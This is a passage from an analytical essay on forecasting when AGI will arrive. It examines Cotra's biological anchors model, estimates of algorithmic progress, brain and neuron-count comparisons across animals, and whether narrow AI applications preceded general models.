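Hernandez and Brown, whose study of image classifiers was Cotra's main source, rebuilt six leading models from 2012 to 2019 and trained each one until it matched AlexNet, the 2012 image network on the *Deep Learning* graph. The best model of 2019 needed a forty-fourth of the computation that AlexNet did. A line fitted to the six results gave the halving time of 16 months, which means efficiency grew about 1.7 times a year.

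Cotra had some support from other areas of computing. Commercial software for a standard set of optimization problems had halved its running time every 13 months over 21 years, on fixed hardware. A 2013 survey of six areas of computing suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Cotra then moved her estimate slightly toward slower progress, partly because nobody could yet work directly on a transformative task and such a task might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said many readers would want to change this assumption.

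In the simplified calculation, Cotra's adjustment to the 16-month figure makes the date eight years later. If she had used the figure unadjusted, effective compute would have grown by a factor of 3.1 a year and the date would have been 2044. Using the measured rate of improvement in methods, a factor of 3.0 a year, and keeping her other assumptions gives 2036. Correcting physical compute as well gives 2032.

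Alexander explains the low figure by arguing that matching AlexNet was an easy task, on which researchers had already found most of the savings, and that methods improve much faster on hard tasks. The study provides some evidence for this, since it found halving times between 25 days and six months on other problems, mostly harder ones. But the choice of task can't be the whole explanation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Erdil and Besiroglu in which the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, the same kind of image classification, halved every nine months. Their margin of error, four to 25 months, includes Hernandez and Brown's 16, and six data points were too few to settle the rate.

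### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

To measure how fast methods improve, researchers need each model's training compute, release date and capability. Companies often keep the compute secret, and most tests of ability become too easy within a few years.

One way to measure how fast methods improve is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and draw a line through them. With only a few models the result can be absurd, as Epoch AI's review *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. At that rate methods would improve by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year.

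The other approach is to fit a statistical model. For example, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates each model's overall capability and how capability rises with compute among models trained by the same recipe. It attributes the remaining improvement to better methods. Sticking to one recipe matters because compute and methods have improved together, so their effects are hard to separate.

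Recent estimates differ widely. The oldest in the table is by Ho and colleagues, who studied 231 language models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, covers only models from 2023 to 2025. The other figures, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, come from Epoch AI's review.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Range |
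|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| MIRI, 2025 | 20 | 2 to 200 |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 | 2 to 50 |

MIRI's figure is for catching up, meaning reaching a level of ability that someone else has already reached. Developers can do this with little compute by training a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's ability for 3 percent of the compute. But the first transformative model will have no stronger model to copy. Cotra needed the rate at which better methods make *new* abilities achievable, and catch-up figures probably overstate it.

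The simplified calculation gives 2028 if the rate for methods is 10 instead of 3, and 2034 if the rate is 2. At 50, the top of Epoch AI's range, AGI would have arrived in 2025. All three dates are much earlier than Cotra's, so the case that she underestimated algorithmic progress doesn't depend on which recent estimate is best.

Some of this progress may not be algorithmic. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, came out almost six years apart, and tenfold progress a year would make the later model's methods nearly a million times more efficient. Epoch AI finds that hard to believe, because the two designs aren't that different. Better training data may explain much of the gap. Developers used to train on raw text from the web, and now they filter it heavily and add text that other models wrote for training. Cotra's forecast is the same whether the savings come from data or design, as long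 as they continue.

### Gains that depend on scale

A more serious problem is that some methods save much compute only in very large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small modern transformer and undid its improvements one at a time. Most of the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs (the main design for language before the transformer), together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

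They then trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size. To reach a modest level of performance, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, but to reach a better one it needed 29 times as much. Extended to the training runs of 2023, their results account for a gain of about 3,360-fold:

- 352-fold from replacing LSTMs with early transformers
- 3.7-fold from the Chinchilla finding on how to divide compute between parameters and text
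- about 2.6-fold from everything else.

Only the last part doesn't depend on scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates it at about 9 percent a year, far less than the 30 percent Cotra assumed.

This doesn't make her forecast right, because developers did scale up and so got the larger gains, but it changes how far ahead one can extend the 10.7. The calculation multiplies growth in compute by growth in efficiency as if they were independent. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress since 2017 came from ever larger training runs making fuller use of one invention. If spending then stalled, efficiency would grow more slowly too, and dates beyond the early 2030s would move back by more than the lost spending alone implies. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also points to compute as the main driver,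 attributing 88 percent of the best models' performance to scale, up from 77 percent earlier in its data.

However, Gundlach and colleagues ran only small experiments, using at most about 10¹⁸ FLOP, and extrapolated the results to about 10²³. They also relied on published estimates for some improvements and didn't test better data or reinforcement learning. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. It guesses that both matter. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of automation and growth, has the same weakness as Cotra's forecast. It treats effective compute as a single quantity and leaves out differences between scales, as the paper acknowledges.

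### One bad number or an unsound method

Alexander concludes that "mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project". The evidence up to 2025 supports his view that the parameter was algorithmic progress, which Cotra misjudged even though her estimate of physical compute was about right.

He does fault how she handled uncertainty. Her model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had warned that it was overconfident because it used single values for the price of compute and for algorithmic progress. Using a range for each would have widened the forecast and shown how much it depended on them. The blogger nostalgebraist had complained that the model looked complicated but actually depended on one or two guesses. He mainly meant the falling price of computation, but mentioned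 algorithmic progress in passing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, rejected the whole approach. He distrusted the anchors and expected some new idea to make the calculation irrelevant. He argued that if existing methods weren't going to produce results until the 2050s, people would look for better ones and probably find them sooner. Alexander replies that no such new idea has arrived, and that deep learning simply produced results early. The closest thing is the reasoning models of 2024, which use extra computation to work through a problem before they answer. Alexander considers that change too small to explain a twenty-year error. Yudkowsky disagrees, and says he had always meant that even a modest advance within deep learning could invalidate the forecast if it used computation more efficiently.

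Yudkowsky's date was better, but reasoning models can't be the main reason for that. Ho and colleagues measured roughly threefold progress a year in data that ends in 2023, before those models existed.

Critics also object to averaging the anchors. Rough estimates often work because their errors partly cancel. If a calculation has five steps and each is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the answer is typically off by a factor of less than five. But that requires every step to be roughly right. When one anchor is a count of computation in nematodes and another is based on a human childhood, critics say, an average only hides the fact that nobody knows how much computation is required. Alexander replies that the extremes cancel out, and that using only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the date. This is true, but it means the forecast rests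 almost entirely on that one anchor.

David Schneider-Joseph, a reader of Alexander's blog, found a different weakness, which Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had to estimate how far the algorithms of 2020 trailed the brain. Schneider-Joseph says she put the gap at a factor of about 300, give or take ten, partly by comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, yet the model uses the result as the gap in 2020 and counts all later progress from there.

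The size of the possible error depends on how fast methods improve. If the computation needed halves every two and a half years, twenty years of progress reduces it by a factor of 256. If efficiency triples every year, the factor is more than three billion. Correcting Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, which was too low, therefore makes any error in the choice of starting year matter far more. Alexander thinks the problem may be smaller, because Cotra also compared networks with animals that have similar numbers of neurons. That comparison does use the actual abilities of 2020's networks, though judging whether a network is as impressive as a bee is imprecise.

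### Whether a date near 2030 confirms the anchors

When a corrected forecast agrees with current opinion, it can make the anchors seem right. One way to test this is to calculate the date for each anchor separately, starting from GPT-3's 3.2 × 10²³ FLOP and again ignoring limits on spending.

| Anchor | Median FLOP | Date at 2.4 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2032 | 2024 |
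| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2040 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2046 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2058 | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2066 | 2037 |

At Cotra's rate, the anchors give dates spread over 34 years. At the measured rate, the dates all fall within 13 years, and a tenfold change in the compute requirement moves the date by less than a year. Almost any anchor, including one with no connection to biology, would now give a date within several years of 2030, so the new date is evidence about growth rates and provides very little evidence about the brain. Crox's work supports this, because he got his date by replacing the compute requirement with an estimate based on what models could already do.

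Recent history counts against only the lowest anchor. By these figures, effective compute passed 10²⁸ FLOP around 2024, but the economy hasn't begun to grow ten times faster. Alexander goes further and rules out a horizon of seconds, because METR has found that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds. But METR measures how long a task takes a person, which is different from Cotra's horizon length. A model trained with feedback every second might still learn to do tasks that take days.

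Even after AGI arrives, we might not be able to tell which anchor was closest. Suppose it arrives in 2030, after physical compute has grown 3.6-fold a year for ten years. Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress is twofold to fiftyfold a year, so effective compute would be between about 10³² and 10⁴⁶ FLOP. Four of the six anchors lie between those two figures.

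## Is brain size a sound guide to when AGI arrives?

Almost any anchor now gives a similar date, so the case for brain comparisons has to depend on their two assumptions, that AGI needs a machine of roughly the brain's scale and that a machine of that scale is enough.

### Whether a machine has to match the brain

Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue from 2021, argued that the date of AGI depends on three things:

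- how much computing power people have
- how much they know about building minds
- how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge.

Yudkowsky was confident that AGI would come, because the available computing power rises while the amount AGI requires falls, so at some point the first must exceed the second. But only the available computing power was on a graph, and nobody can work out from that alone when it will be enough. He compares this with a joke law of his, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end, because nobody knows the current minimum.

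Forecasts based on brain size assume that engineers will need about as much computation as biology does. Yudkowsky thinks this is no better than comparing energy use. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expected AGI to arrive when computers could use 20 watts. ENIAC already used about 150,000 watts in 1945. We know enough about food and electricity to see that the energy comparison is silly. In his view, the computation comparison seems more sensible only because we know so little about how brains compute.

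In Scott Alexander's account of the dispute, *Biological Anchors* (2022), Karnofsky replies that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI had steadily improved as it used more power and had reached insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. He thinks computation does have a record like that. This is a fair reply, but it bases the case for computation more on the history of AI than on biology.

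Yudkowsky also thinks a machine could in principle need less computation than a brain. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything the brain does in half a second takes at most about 100 steps in a row. A chip can do billions of steps in a row each second. It can imitate 1,000 simultaneous steps by doing them one at a time, but 1,000 slow processors generally can't speed up 1,000 steps that each depend on the one before. The brain therefore has to do some jobs in ways that take more computation. A more efficient design is possible, but we can't infer from this how soon anyone will find one, and today's networks still do most of their arithmetic in parallel.

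Alexander illustrates the objection with a Victorian who wants to predict when space travel will arrive. The Victorian reasons that the moon travels through space, so ships will too once they are as big as the moon. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 meters long, and ships doubled in length roughly every 18 years. If the moon were 350 kilometers wide (it is really ten times wider), ships would need 10.8 doublings to match it, which puts the first spaceship in 2052.

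Cotra partly answered this kind of objection by arguing that knowledge and computation can substitute for each other. People with no idea how to build a mind could rerun evolution until one appeared, if they had enormous amounts of computing power. Better ideas reduce the computation needed, and her model counts this as algorithmic progress. The remaining disagreement is about whether ideas arrive steadily enough for the required computation to fall with a single halving time.

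Yudkowsky proposed using past progress to test the claim that better methods halve the compute requirement every two to three years. If the claim is true, methods from before the transformer should have been able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with only about twice the compute. Yudkowsky doubted this, and experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest he was right, since the transformer's advantage over older networks was much more than twofold and grew with scale.

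Chess gives a similar result. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who had helped Cotra, compared the program that won the 1995 computer championship with a modern one. According to *Biological Anchors*, he found that modern software could have won with a fiftieth of the computation. But the old software basically can't reach modern strength, however much computation it gets. A halving time describes how fast the computation needed for an old achievement falls, and AGI would be a new achievement.

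Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, replied that the ideas come largely from having more computing power. Over the history of AI, computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude and the number of researchers by only a few. Researchers also tend to find new methods once they have enough computing power to experiment with. The image network of 2012 fits this account well, because its main ingredients were decades old but earlier chips had been too slow.

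If Shulman is right, computing power can help predict when AGI will arrive, even though knowledge matters. Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the discussion, noted that researchers who always find the best method for their hardware will match the brain by the time they have its computing power, and sooner if the brain's own method is wasteful. The date when researchers have the brain's computing power would then be the latest date for AGI, not the earliest. For the computation needed to run a brain, that date passed years ago without AGI, so the argument can only work for the computation needed for training.

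Five years later, Yudkowsky's criticism of the method has held up better than his expectations about AI. He suspected that GPT-3's architecture, scaled up to brain size with the training methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Kimi K3 is still a transformer, with 16 times as many parameters as GPT-3, and it can do far more. Developers have also changed the design and added reinforcement learning, so this isn't a clean test of his prediction, but the route from GPT-3 to today's models involved fewer surprises than he expected. Researchers have also begun to draw his second graph by estimating algorithmic progress, though the estimates are very uncertain, and nobody has the third graph yet.

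### More knowledge in fewer connections

Geoffrey Hinton, who did much of the early work on neural networks, offered more direct evidence in 2023. He observed that the brain has about 100 trillion connections and the largest language models had at most a trillion, yet GPT-4 contained hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that backpropagation might be a better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses.

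The observation still holds for K3. The brain has at least 36 times as many synapses as K3 has parameters, yet no person knows as much about as many subjects.

But the comparison is a little unfair, because the brain also has to see, hear and move a body. If language takes up about a tenth of the brain, as one estimate used below assumes, the relevant part has 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ synapses, or 4 to 36 times K3's parameter count. Knowing a lot is also only part of intelligence, and computers have always been good at it. So the observation disproves the claim that a machine needs as many connections as a brain to *know* as much as a person, but it leaves open whether the remaining abilities need more connections, better training or neither.

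Hinton's comparison also shows that the brain has to learn from few experiences using many connections, while a language model has the opposite problem. The smallest Llama 3 model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens for each parameter. A child hears perhaps 100 million words while growing up and has at least a million synapses for each word. The brain and the model may therefore use their connections very differently, in which case a synapse and a parameter aren't interchangeable even as units of storage.

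### Elephants, whales and crows

Elephants have larger brains than people, so they should be cleverer if brain size were enough for general intelligence. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted the neurons in the brain of one adult male African elephant. They cut half of the brain into 381 pieces and ground up the tissue until only the cell nuclei remained intact in a liquid. Then they stained the nuclei of neurons, counted them in small samples and scaled up, which works because the liquid is uniform.

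| | Elephant | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 257 billion neurons | 86 billion |
| Cerebellum | 251 billion | about 69 billion |
| Cerebral cortex | 5.6 billion | 16.3 billion |

The elephant has three times as many neurons as a person, but 97.5 percent of them are in the cerebellum. A speculative explanation is that its trunk is very hard to control. Its cortex has twice the mass of a human cortex but only a third as many neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues conclude that the number of neurons in the cortex explains human abilities better than the number in the whole brain. By their figures, gorillas and orangutans have about 9 billion cortical neurons, chimpanzees 8 billion, and baboons and macaques between 1 and 3 billion.

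Whales used to be the main exception. Earlier counts gave the minke whale about 13 billion cortical neurons and the pilot whale more than 37 billion, over twice the human number. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), from the same laboratory, report only 3.2 billion cortical neurons in a minke whale. They attribute the old figure to thin sampling. The earlier team had looked at 12 or 13 of more than 3,000 slices and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, less than one for each spot they examined. The new count also comes from a single animal, but individuals are unlikely to differ by a factor of four. If other whales follow the same pattern, even the largest have only about 5 billion cortical neurons.

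Birds fit the pattern too. A raven's brain is tiny next to a great ape's, but a study comparing the two is titled *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Densely packed neurons may explain this. According to *Different ways of evolving tool-using brains in teleosts and amniotes*, parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. Some crows and parrots have as many neurons in the pallium, the region that includes the cortex in mammals, as some primates do.

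*Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* cites studies in which primates' absolute brain size predicted their performance on tasks much better than the usual measure of brain size relative to body size. Among carnivores, both absolute and relative size helped predict which species could open a puzzle box.

Some biologists think this overrates neuron counts. Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues (2025), in *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, call them noisy predictors that few studies have tested directly. Mice with more neurons didn't perform better. Across primates, body mass accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in the number of forebrain neurons, and humans have about as many as expected for a primate of our weight. Caspar and colleagues had once cited whales as animals with more cortical neurons than people but no greater intelligence, and they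 withdrew that argument after the recount. Barton and Barrett, in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025), object to treating the brain as a general-purpose computer that some species have more of than others.

If large animals need many of their neurons to run large bodies, an AI without a body may not need an equivalent of those neurons. The human brain would then be a less useful target, even as a rough guide.

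But if cortical neurons are the right thing to count, the target for a network falls from 100 billion to 16 billion, and the textbook's date moves from 2055 to about 2049. On the same trend, a network with as many units as a chimpanzee has cortical neurons would arrive only two and a half years earlier. Either a factor of two in size makes an enormous difference, or much of the gap between chimpanzees and people comes from something other than size. Culture is an obvious candidate. People had brains of about today's size for well over 100,000 years before anyone farmed or wrote, so even a human brain can't do most of what we now expect of AGI without other people to learn from.

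### What a child learns from

A network of the right size still has to learn, and networks are much worse at learning from limited experience than children are. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which amount to around 100,000 times as many words as a child hears.

Words are only a small part of what a child takes in, but sight can't be the main reason children need so little language, because children who are born blind also learn to talk and reason. They miss nearly all of the data that sighted people receive. The optic nerves carry something like 10⁷ bits per second, or 10¹⁶ bits over the first 30 years. At 10 bits per token, Llama 3's training text contains 1.5 × 10¹⁴ bits, so by this measure a sighted person has had about 70 times more data by age 30.

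In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition that began in 2023, researchers train language models on 100 million words or fewer. The winning design in the first round did better on the competition's language tests than some models trained on trillions of words. Those tests mostly cover grammar and basic understanding, so the result doesn't show that 100 million words are enough to train a useful assistant. In the second round, in 2024, entries that used more training compute tended to score higher, and no model trained on both pictures and text beat the organizers' baselines.

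Computation can make up for some missing data. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford limited themselves to 200 million tokens of text but set no limit on computation. They trained on the same text many times, did much more to keep the model from memorizing it, and combined the predictions of several models. They estimated that the standard recipe would need about five times as much data to match the result. Closing a 100,000-fold gap would take about seven separate fivefold gains.

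The amount of training text required is a serious problem for the idea that brain scale is enough for AGI. By the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, a network with 10¹⁴ parameters should train on 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, more than 100 times as many as Llama 3. Developers who could afford a brain-sized network would still need to find that much text or a training method that requires less.

It matters less for a job that a model can learn once, because developers can copy the trained model to any number of machines, whereas every human doctor has to go through medical school. It matters more for work where data is scarce, such as learning how a particular company works or starting a new field of science.

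### Matching networks with parts of brains

In 2022, Jacob Cannell, a writer on AI and neuroscience, tried to show that the ability of any well-designed learning system, whether a brain or an artificial network, is roughly proportional to its lifetime computation. Lifetime computation is the system's operations per second multiplied by the time it spends learning. For an artificial network, this is its training compute.

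For a brain, he multiplied synapses by about 100 operations per second and by the time to maturity. A honey bee has about 10⁹ synapses and matures in 10⁶ seconds, which gives 10¹⁷ operations. The same method gives about 10²⁵ for a person by the age of 30, ten times the total that follows from Carlsmith's central estimate. He then set brains, and parts of brains, beside networks with similar abilities:

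| Brain or part of one | Operations | Network | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey bee | 10¹⁷ | AlexNet, which classifies images | 5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Owl monkey's visual cortex | 10²¹ | CLIP, an OpenAI vision model | 10²¹ |
| Raven | 2 × 10²² | VPT, which plays Minecraft | 5 × 10²² |
| Human language areas | 10²⁴ | Chinchilla | 6 × 10²³ |
| Whole human brain | 10²⁵ | none in 2022 | |

Comparing a vision model with visual cortex is more sensible than comparing it with a whole brain, because the model and visual cortex do similar jobs. Cannell also had evidence that models and the corresponding brain areas work in similar ways. Brain-imaging studies had found that language models and the brain's language areas form similar internal representations, and that on some tests the better models could predict all the brain activity that any model could explain.

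The ranking by ability is the weak point. Cannell placed VPT between a cat and a raven, but no test could be given to all three, and a different judge could move any pair up or down by a factor of ten or more. The match for language is the most convincing, since people and language models can at least answer the same questions.

Cannell expected AI about as capable as people between 2026 and 2032, and gave AGI a 75 percent chance by 2032. He considered the possible objection that some animals have large brains but aren't as intelligent as people. He attributed the pilot whale's lower intelligence, despite its apparent 37 billion cortical neurons, to its shorter childhood and dull surroundings. If the minke recount applies to pilot whales too, that explanation is unnecessary.

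The last row of the table has held up less well. If training compute has grown fivefold a year since GPT-3, the largest run passed 10²⁵ FLOP around 2022 and is now near 5 × 10²⁷, some 500 times Cannell's figure for a person. If capability were strictly proportional to compute, today's models would be far more capable than any human in every respect. They are in some respects, but they still fell short of an employee's standard in Epoch AI's recent test. Cannell did say that computation only sets an upper limit on what a system can do, and that AGI might need new algorithms as well. If so, his figure still helps to explain why the networks of 2012 couldn't hold a conversation. But it can't be used to predict when the remaining abilities will arrive, because models are no longer held back by having less computation than a human lifetime.

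### Bounds instead of a date

Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, accepts most of the criticisms of Cotra's model but still finds it useful for showing which dates would be surprising. Unlike a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature and arrive at a best guess, Cotra's model leaves out things that will almost certainly matter, such as the difficulty of setting up good training tasks. It also assumes a brute-force approach that Karnofsky didn't expect anyone to use.

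His own probabilities for transformative AI, and the range he thought a reasonable person could defend, were:

| By | Karnofsky | Defensible range |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about 67% | 33% to 90% |

He reasoned that by 2060 developers would have enough compute for almost any training run that seemed necessary, and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would be mildly surprised if they hadn't succeeded by then. By mild surprise he normally means a 60 to 65 percent chance of success, but he lowered it to 50 percent because he thought so large a claim carried a burden of proof.

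Yudkowsky objects that a bound of this kind assumes the brute-force method would work at all. If it wouldn't, no amount of computing power would guarantee AGI. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the GPT design would probably work, given enough computation and a few more decades of ideas. The progress of transformers since then supports his view.

His dates have held up less well than his reasoning. At the measured growth rates, developers would have abundant compute about 25 years earlier than he projected. That changes only half of his argument, because he also counted on 40 years of research and data collection, which faster chips don't shorten. Even so, 50 percent now looks too low as a ceiling on the chance of AGI by 2036. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says current discussion covers dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates come mostly from people who expect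 today's approach to fail.

The bound can move by a quarter of a century within five years without any new discovery about brains, so it depends mostly on growth rates. If growth in spending or efficiency stalls, it will move back.

### What each premise allows

The claim that AGI needs a machine on the scale of the brain has little support left. Engineers don't have to copy the brain's method, language models already hold more knowledge than a person does while using fewer connections, and some of the brain's neurons probably serve a body, which an AI lacks. A size comparison therefore can't give an earliest date for AGI, and the fact that K3 is dozens or thousands of times smaller than a brain is not a reason to expect a long wait.

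Brain scale has been enough for general intelligence in one system, the human brain, after two decades of growing up among other people. This proves that general intelligence is physically possible at that size and on 20 watts. Brain scale would also be enough for a machine, provided someone had a training method that works and the experience to train it on. With that condition, a comparison based on training compute can support a rough latest date for AGI, of the kind Karnofsky had in mind, but a count of units or parameters can't, because it leaves out the training.

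The remaining premise is that machines will keep growing at a known rate. Any forecast of this type now depends mostly on that premise, which has nothing to do with biology.

Someone who expects AGI to take decades therefore needs a reason other than the size of today's networks. The best reason in this evidence is that these networks need so much experience to learn.

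## Have narrow applications come first, as many expected?

By 2016 researchers knew that neural networks need huge amounts of training data, which was one reason many people expected AI to stay narrow for a long time. The usual view was that general AI was decades away, while systems that recognized speech, labeled images, translated text or recommended products already worked well and made money. The textbook that predicted brain-sized networks in the 2050s came out that year.

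### The view in 2016

The National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2016) gave the US government's view. It listed trip planning, shopping recommendations and ad targeting among the commercial services that ran on narrow AI. The council saw a "broad chasm" between these and general AI, and agreed with what it described as the consensus of industry experts, that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades". President Obama's science adviser and chief technology officer wrote in their cover letter that machines were very unlikely to match people's broad intelligence in the next 20 years, that is, before 2036.

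The experts' dates ranged from 2030 to centuries from now, according to a footnote, so they agreed less than the word "consensus" suggests. But the council had reasons for caution. Each narrow problem had seemed to need its own methods, so nobody could extend one solution to the rest. AI researchers also had a history of excessive optimism. Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took 40.

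Andrew Ng, who had founded Google's deep-learning team and now ran AI at the Chinese search company Baidu, told business audiences much the same. "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars," he said at a conference that March, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*. In *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* (Ng 2016), he acknowledged that a breakthrough might make higher levels of intelligence possible but saw "no clear path yet".

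Three predictions tend to get mixed up here:

- Narrow systems would make money before general ones did.
- Narrow systems would remain the main form of AI for decades.
- General systems, once they existed, would mostly do narrow jobs.

### Why narrow systems paid first

Ng explained that almost all recent progress had come from supervised learning, in which software learns from examples to turn an input into a simple response, such as a recording into a transcript. His rule of thumb was that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI could probably automate it then or soon after.

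Narrow tasks have clear goals. To train a model, developers need a score that software can calculate and improve. The council's example is a company that wants to spot fraudulent logins. It has records of past attempts, each marked fraudulent or genuine, so it can score a model by how many it gets right. Nobody could write down a score like that for general intelligence.

Companies also had the data. By Ng's figures, a photo tagger needs up to hundreds of thousands of labeled pictures, and a speech recognizer needs tens of thousands of hours of audio with transcripts. Search engines and online shops collect a lot of data in their normal business. Ng thought leading teams could copy each other's software within a year or two but could rarely get each other's data, so a company that built a narrow system could expect to keep the profit.

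Narrow applications came first partly because they could be useful despite their mistakes. Even the best models of 2016 sometimes failed bizarrely. An image classifier, for example, could identify an object with high confidence in what looked to a person like random noise. Such a mistake does almost no harm when the job is to recommend a film, so companies could release an imperfect system and improve it later, whereas a research project on general AI would have had nothing to sell for years.

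Narrow applications did come first. The research firm IDC put AI-related revenue at $8 billion in 2016 and expected it to exceed $47 billion by 2020, according to Stanford's 2017 profile *Andrew Ng*. General-purpose models earned little until ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

Self-driving cars are a narrow application that took much longer to reach the market. Ng listed "deciding if a car is about to hit a pedestrian" among the tasks that were ready to be automated, because it takes a person less than a second. But a wrong answer can kill someone, and the most dangerous situations are rare, so there is little data on them. Self-driving cars finished a long desert race in 2005, but Waymo, Google's sister company, didn't open its driverless taxis to the general public until 2020.

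### How a narrow task produced general models

The second prediction began to fail within four years because of the method Ng had described. Language models learn to predict the next word, which is an A-to-B task where A is the text so far and B is the word that follows. Nobody has to label the data because the text already contains the next word. Predicting it well takes grammar, facts and some reasoning, so one model learned many abilities that its developers hadn't trained separately.

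Ng's one-second rule soon stopped describing the limits of AI. Benjamin Todd scored his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He notes that by April 2026 the best models had an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person three hours, which is more than 10,000 times Ng's limit.

General models then overtook specialized ones in several fields. In 2024, the organizers of the main annual translation contest tested general language models alongside dedicated systems. Human judges put one general model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the top group for most of the language pairs.

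OpenAI entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for high-school students, with a version of its o1 model that had extra training in programming and followed hand-designed strategies for generating and choosing solutions. It finished around the middle of the field. A general model, o3, later reached the gold-medal standard on the same problems without those strategies. This isn't a clean comparison, because o3 was also newer and had more training. But a company that builds a specialized system faces the same situation in practice, because the next general model may beat it.

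Mathematics followed the same course. In 2024, two Google DeepMind systems designed for mathematics solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated the problems into a formal language. A year later, a version of the company's general model, Gemini, solved five of that year's six problems in ordinary English and within the contest's time limit. Todd gives the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI, as 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. He adds that in the same month AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous open questions that each carry a million-dollar award, though formal validation could take several years.

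These models still get a lot of specialized training. Developers train them especially heavily on code and mathematics, where software can check the answers, and Moonshot used reinforcement learning in hundreds of areas to improve Kimi K3. Developers now combine many narrow training programs in one network. This differs from the separate products of 2016, but also from a system that is good at everything without specialized training.

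### Where specialized systems still lead

Protein structure is probably the clearest case. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of building blocks, learned from about 170,000 structures that scientists had worked out in the laboratory. The task meets all of Ng's conditions, with a precise goal and a large public collection of correct answers. Written text contains little information about these structures, so a language model's general training helps it less here. A general model can run AlphaFold or a similar program as a tool when a task requires a structure.

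Waymo's taxis also run on software built for driving, and by spring 2025 they were giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week. In 2024 the company's researchers tried a general model, building an experimental driving system called EMMA on Gemini. It planned routes well in tests, but they reported that it could handle only a few camera frames at a time, used no laser or radar measurements, and took a lot of computation. A car has to react within a fraction of a second with the computers it carries, so these are serious drawbacks, though faster chips could remove some of them.

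Advertising is the biggest business in narrow AI, though it gets little attention. Google and Meta took in more than $400 billion from ads in 2024, and they use systems trained specifically to choose which ads people see. It's impossible to say how much of this revenue is due to AI. But narrow AI may still bring in more revenue than general models, even if general models now do most of the tasks people associate with AI.

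### Drexler's services

If specialized systems had stayed ahead everywhere, they might still have led to general ability. Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, explained how in *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler 2019). He called the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, where a service is anything an AI system does for someone, such as translation or image recognition. His argument runs:

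1. Advances in AI will gradually automate human tasks.
2. AI research and development consists of human tasks, such as choosing a design, training a model and testing it.
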